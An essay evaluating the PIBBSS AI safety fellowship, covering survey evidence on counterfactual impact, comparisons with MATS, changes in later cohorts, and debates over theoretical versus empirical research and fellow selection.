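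Programmes can also ask participants what they would have done otherwise. Among the MATS scholars, 50% said they might have done independent research that summer, 46% might have built up their skills on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company (they could choose several answers). One scholar would have been writing a thesis in pure mathematics, probably unrelated to alignment. Another would have done the same internship with the same mentor, but remotely and in what they considered a much worse environment. MATS may have changed the first scholar's field, while it mostly improved the second's working conditions.

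Only 17 of the 60 MATS scholars answered an optional question comparing the programme with what they would otherwise have done that summer, and all 17 thought the alternative would have been less useful. People are not very reliable judges of such alternatives, and the grateful ones may be the most likely to reply. Still, answers like these would have made the claim about counterfactual transitions in 2023 easier to assess.

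In its review of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS judged that the programme had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of the 20 fellows, because many of them had previously had little or no exposure to AI risk. Prior exposure is a sensible criterion, since it would rule out a fellow who had just come from MATS, but it can't show that the 12 would have stayed out of the field without the fellowship. The organisers were also judging their own programme. For 2023, Nora and Dusan say the outcomes were better but give no number. If they meant that a larger share of fellows benefited, the programme would need to have had that kind of impact on at least 11 of the 18. They may instead have meant that fellows' moves into the field were firmer, or that more experienced people made them.

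### What other rounds measured

The 2023 retrospective has fewer survey figures than the reviews of the rounds before and after it.

| Round | Mentors' assessments | Evidence on careers |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS 2022 | 8 of 10 respondents called it an equal or better use of their time, including 6 who called it strictly better; there were 14 mentors | Organisers judged 12 of 20 fellows significantly affected |
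| PIBBSS 2023 | Favourable summary and seven quotations, no scores | Kinds of career move, without counts |
| PIBBSS 2024 | 6 of 8 rated outcomes 7/10 or higher; 8 of 9 were at least somewhat likely to mentor again | Several named fellows |
| MATS summer 2023 | Average of 8.1/10 for how strongly mentors supported the research continuing | Left to a later report |

The 2022 question was the most useful of these because it had mentors compare the fellowship with other ways they could have spent their time. Of the ten mentors who responded, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time, and two did not. Four others did not respond, and they may have been busy or unimpressed.

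The 2024 review gives stronger evidence about careers because it names people. PIBBSS describes Matthew Clarke's move from biomedical research into AI safety, and says that Agustín Martínez Suñé received a postdoc offer as a direct result of the fellowship. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, took up singular learning theory. Outsiders can check what these people do now, but the claim that the fellowship led directly to the postdoc offer still depends on PIBBSS's judgement. PIBBSS made the full review available only to funders.

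A rating of 7/10 or higher may mean less than it seems to. Rocket and colleagues used the same threshold in the summary of their review, where they wrote that mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 or higher for 94% of scholars. A commenter objected that people inflate such scores and that a 7 or 8 is roughly neutral, so the figure means something closer to "6% of scholars failed". The MATS team replied that mentors had given 28% of the projects a 9 and 18% a 10, and replaced its graph, which had cut off the 10s. A MATS mentor also said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about. PIBBSS published no such breakdown for 2024, so it is unclear how enthusiastic its six mentors were.

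MATS scholars were also very likely to recommend the programme, with an average score of 8.9/10 and no score below 6. Another commenter cared much less about this number. To decide whether to donate, they would want to know whether the research was good and whether the programme produced people who went on to do important work. They asked which outputs and scholars the team was most excited about, and suspected that a handful of each accounted for most of the impact.

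The MATS team agreed that the top one to five scholars might well be responsible for most of it. But the team said that a scholar's research and career are hard to evaluate until 3 to 12 months after the programme, and that it had begun surveying alumni for a later report. It also expected to have more impact by training researchers than through the research they did that summer, and some of its mentors told scholars to change direction often rather than focus on output. Another commenter thought that good original work during a programme was still a strong sign of potential, unless the mentor had supplied a ready-made project.

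By this standard, the PIBBSS retrospective is better than its lack of scores suggests. It describes all 18 projects and says which results the organisers found most exciting, and several of the mentors it quotes make clear that the ideas came from the fellows. If a few people account for most of the value, Weil's move into AI safety could matter more than any average rating. After the 2022 round, PIBBSS suspected that much of the value might come from rare successes, such as attracting a senior scholar. But a programme can also get lucky with one person, and what that fellow would have done otherwise matters more when the programme's case depends heavily on them.

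The MATS review improved because readers challenged it. The Effective Altruism Forum copy of Nora and Dusan's retrospective received only two comments, a compliment and an automatically generated summary.

Later figures from the organisation do not settle whether fellows benefited. In a call for its summer 2026 fellowship, Principles of Intelligence said that past fellows had gone on to AI safety labs, the UK's AI Security Institute, academia and independent research, but did not say how many. The unofficial copy of the home page lists 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". The first three rounds had only 50 fellows, so this total must include people from later rounds or other programmes. It also counts people in universities, although the fellowship recruits from universities. Weil was already a law professor when he became a fellow, so he might have counted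 as placed even if he had done no further work on AI.

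## What did the organisers change in later cohorts, and why?

Nora and Dusan promise in their introduction to share what they learned from running the 2023 round, but the retrospective has no separate section on this. It moves from the views of fellows, mentors and organisers to the list of projects. They hoped to help other programmes learn from mistakes, but they don't describe any of their own. PIBBSS was more open about 2022, with one section on its main updates and another on its successes and failures.

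Readers have to work out the lessons of 2023 from scattered remarks and from what PIBBSS did next. Nora and Dusan thought the Prague residency, the project reports and the symposium had all been worth adding, and later rounds built on them. The retrospective mentions a larger change in research only briefly. Since the second half of 2023, PIBBSS had been moving towards more concrete research directions, guided more by its own view of what was promising.

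### Three months in London

In 2024, PIBBSS moved the fellowship to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. Fellows worked there for all three months, while the 2023 fellows had spent only the second half of the summer together. PIBBSS found London practical and thought it brought fellows into closer contact with the wider field. PIBBSS also hired a dedicated programme director, Clem von Stengel, who organised regular extra events that some fellows valued highly.

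PIBBSS cut the closing retreat to save money, but later wrote that a clean ending to the programme was more valuable than it had expected. It also concluded that the cohort needed to be more cohesive. Cutting the retreat may have made the fellows less cohesive, and so may moving from Prague, where they mostly had each other for company, to a busy London office with plenty of other people to talk to.

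Money was probably tighter in 2024. The funders PIBBSS thanked for that year do not include Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the 2023 round. The cohort also shrank from 18 fellows to 12, one of them part-time, though PIBBSS does not say why.

The 2024 fellows were more senior on average, and PIBBSS credits their seniority for more complete and publishable research. They also worked more with current AI systems. Six of the 12 projects dealt with language models, compared with about five of 18 in 2023. Matthew Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features. He found that these features do not switch on independently and that some combinations are far more common than others. Several projects were still purely theoretical, and one fellow, Shaun Raviv, spent the summer preparing to write about AI safety as a journalist.

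### From one summer round to two rounds a year

For 2025, PIBBSS planned more research support, more help after the fellowship and a better balance between technical and theoretical work. It again aimed the programme at PhD students and postdocs and scheduled it for June to September. The main addition was a track for up to six fellows on cooperation between AI systems, which PIBBSS announced with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sought game theorists, behavioural economists, political scientists and anthropologists, among others, and offered $300 for referring a successful applicant.

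The funded track was a more serious attempt to reach the social sciences than anything PIBBSS had described for 2023. PIBBSS had already named economic, political and legal theory in its 2024 call, but the track also gives people from those fields a topic where their expertise is clearly relevant.

PIBBSS does not appear to have published a review of the 2025 round, so it is unclear how well the track worked. In January 2025, PIBBSS had not yet decided between Berkeley and London. That July, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* named only one PIBBSS fellow on the track, Aron Vallinder, who was in the 2024 cohort.

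The 2025 cohort was probably much larger than the one before. It had at least 23 people if all of the more than 73 alumni that PIBBSS counted by mid-2026 came from the fellowship. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. That is about seven times the 2023 grant, although it may have to cover several rounds.

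The summer 2026 round took place in London, with a stipend of $4,000 a month plus housing support. By then the organisation was using its new name, PrincInt for short, which no longer refers to biological and social systems. It still invited neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and political theorists to apply, so the fellowship's intended audience had hardly changed.

Mathematicians also got their own programmes. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025) invited researchers to spend six weeks at LISA in January and February 2026 working on mathematical approaches to alignment. They were meant to raise philanthropic money afterwards to start research groups or support other projects. PIBBSS ran this pilot with Iliad, an organisation that trains people in technical alignment. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, the pilot became two programmes, a month-long taught course and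 a three-month research fellowship run with PrincInt from June to August 2026.

The course covers reinforcement learning, learning theory, interpretability and agent foundations, and participants who do well can get a place on the research fellowship. This is close to the teaching PIBBSS had wanted to add after its first round in 2022. But Iliad selects for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, so an evolutionary biologist would be less likely to get in than a mathematician, despite having more use for the course.

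For its first winter round, PIBBSS (2026) planned to bring about 20 fellows to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It would give them $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. The table shows what happened to the main features of the 2023 round.

| Feature in 2023 | Later rounds |
|---|---|
| Six weeks together in Prague | Three months in London in 2024; about three months in Cape Town |
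| Three project reports per fellow | Structured reporting continued in 2024 |
| Closing symposium | Continued in 2024; planned for Cape Town |
| Opening and closing retreats | Opening retreat only in 2024; both planned for Cape Town |
| Some fellows without a mentor | Cape Town call promises a dedicated mentor |

PIBBSS may still offer some places without a mentor, despite the last row. Its 2023 publicity also promised an experienced mentor, but a few fellows worked without one.

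### Ammann's second thoughts about theory

Ammann stepped down as director in June 2024 to join Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA. She announced that Nešić would keep running operations and that Lucas Teixeira, who had been managing the affiliates' research, would lead the research side. Ammann had started on the new research direction herself, so it did not come only from the new leaders.

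She explained why in a September 2024 comment on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a LessWrong post about his donation. After two years of PIBBSS, she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". Her thinking had been changing since summer 2023 and had shaped the organisation's strategy since early 2024.

This is hard to guess from the retrospective, where the organisers are enthusiastic about how much better the 2023 research was than the previous year's. The two views are compatible, since research can improve a lot without becoming good enough. But someone deciding whether to fund the programme would have wanted to know both.

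Ammann remained enthusiastic about theory, but she thought researchers who rely on theory alone struggle to tell which question to pursue next, or whether they are making progress at all. She had seen many compelling lines of thought come to nothing because researchers didn't have to turn abstract ideas into something they could test. She wanted theories that make predictions about real systems and eventually help people design systems that do what their designers intended.

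Ammann's example of success was PIBBSS-supported work on computational mechanics by Adam Shai and colleagues. The theory describes how an ideal predictor's beliefs should change as it reads a sequence, and those beliefs form a geometric pattern. Shai's team looked for and found this pattern inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. PIBBSS (2024) described the write-up as the most upvoted research post of the year on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. She admitted that the ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS got involved, so the case is weaker evidence of whether PIBBSS can help at an earlier stage.

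She thought PIBBSS could be most useful at that earlier stage. She borrowed technology readiness levels, a scale for how close an invention is to practical use, and applied them to research ideas. PIBBSS would take ideas at levels 1 to 3 and develop them to levels 5 to 7, where they have some evidence behind them and can win support elsewhere.

Her argument applies less well to the mathematical projects of 2023, because a proof or a counterexample is also feedback. The theorem about reflective stability that one mentor praised, for example, didn't need an experiment to show that it was progress. But a proof can't show whether its definitions fit any AI system that people will actually build, so her point still holds on that question.

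Ammann therefore wanted about 10 to 15% of each cohort to be people or projects in empirical machine learning. She thought their work would be useful and that their presence made the group better than it would be with a share of 0 to 5%. Above 20%, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential, especially as MATS already served that kind of researcher.

In a cohort of 12, her target amounts to one or two fellows. Whether the 2024 round met it depends on who counts. At least three fellows (Clarke, Vallinder and Baram Sosis) studied language models empirically, which is 25% of the cohort. But Clarke came from biomedicine, and a biologist who learns to study neural networks is the sort of person PIBBSS wants to attract. PIBBSS seems to have felt that the mix had narrowed, since it resolved to restore the diversity of research directions that it considers its usual strength.

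### Was PIBBSS becoming too conventional?

Kidd feared that it was. About half of the technical research at MATS was basic and half applied, which he considered the better overall mix. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he valued PIBBSS for mainly supporting "blue sky" research, which is often unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than he expects. For instance, early AI systems might fail to help with alignment research, or AI capabilities might suddenly outgrow the methods that had kept them safe. Such research would also be more valuable if advanced AI took longer to arrive.

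He therefore thought it would be a mistake for PIBBSS to move towards mainstream interpretability, even if that attracted more funding. In his view, the field needed a home for "weird ideas", and he knew of none more reputable than PIBBSS.

A commenter doubted the premise, arguing that even if researchers made good progress on agent foundations, AI companies would press ahead with much easier methods that only work if AI improves gradually. If AI did improve gradually, those methods would probably be enough, and if it didn't, the companies would not have used the harder ones anyway. Kidd replied that the speed of improvement mattered less to him than how long it takes to reach advanced AI. He also saw a use for agent foundations if people have to oversee alignment research done by AI. The commenter called this probably the most persuasive argument for such work. By this argument, theory could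 be valuable even if no company builds a system on it, because people could use it to check what AI systems doing the research propose.

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had recently mentored for PIBBSS, pushed back on Kidd's fear of a pivot, noting that many people would consider Bloom himself mainstream. According to Ammann, Bloom favoured a share of empirical machine learning similar to hers. Von Stengel was keener on basic research than Kidd and agreed that PIBBSS should embrace the weird, but thought such research benefits hugely from close contact with experiments. On that view, PIBBSS could do more work with current models without neglecting basic questions.

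Teixeira answered that new conceptual frameworks, free from the pressure of short-term applications, were still the central focus. Nobody can yet study the AI systems that worry alignment researchers most, so PIBBSS has always relied on stand-ins such as brains and societies. Current language models are another, arguably closer, stand-in. Teixeira preferred testing ideas on them quickly to working from philosophy to mathematics and only then to engineering.

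Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work did not seem to depend much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira said yes, and would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances around them. They probably did, but learning from steam engines over several years is a much looser requirement than getting immediate feedback. If PIBBSS accepts feedback that slow, its new emphasis excludes very little.

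Teixeira thought the fellowship should not be limited to one person's research taste. The affiliate programme reflected Teixeira's preferences more closely, while the fellowship was meant to take bigger risks. Teixeira saw a case for hosting research outside those preferences, especially after the recent turn towards policy and public communication at MIRI, an institute long known for agent foundations.

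Later calls mostly support Teixeira. Mathematical alignment and cooperation between AI systems are not mainstream interpretability, and even the interpretability positions that PrincInt advertised with the Fields Institute in Toronto were for mathematicians, on topics such as applying renormalisation, a technique from physics, to neural networks. But the calls only show whom the organisation hoped to attract, so the list of 2025 projects would be better evidence.

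### Did PIBBSS publish how it selects fellows?

Kidd wanted PIBBSS to publish how it sets research priorities as well as how it selects applicants. Von Stengel agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS did not do it very well. Nešić replied that the selection stages were already on the website, and described them. People who knew PIBBSS well, such as board members, alumni and former mentors, read the CVs and letters of motivation. Applicants then did trial tasks, including a research proposal, before interviews and matching with a mentor.

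Nešić added that PIBBSS had raised its standards as it became more popular, so the number of people who passed the first stage had stayed the same for two years. This suggests that the 2024 round was harder to get into than the 2023 round, but Nešić gave no figures. The Cape Town call includes neither figures nor scoring criteria, so PIBBSS has met Kidd's request only in part.

The missing details matter more now that the fellowship has grown. In 2024, Nešić thought the system would need to become more robust if that happened, and PIBBSS has since gone from 12 fellows a year to two rounds in 2026, with about 20 places in Cape Town alone. Teixeira also wrote that mentors make the final decisions. Kidd had said PIBBSS differed from MATS partly because MATS chose people to suit its mentors. If PIBBSS mentors also make the final choice, an applicant with an unusual idea still has to find an established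 researcher who likes it.
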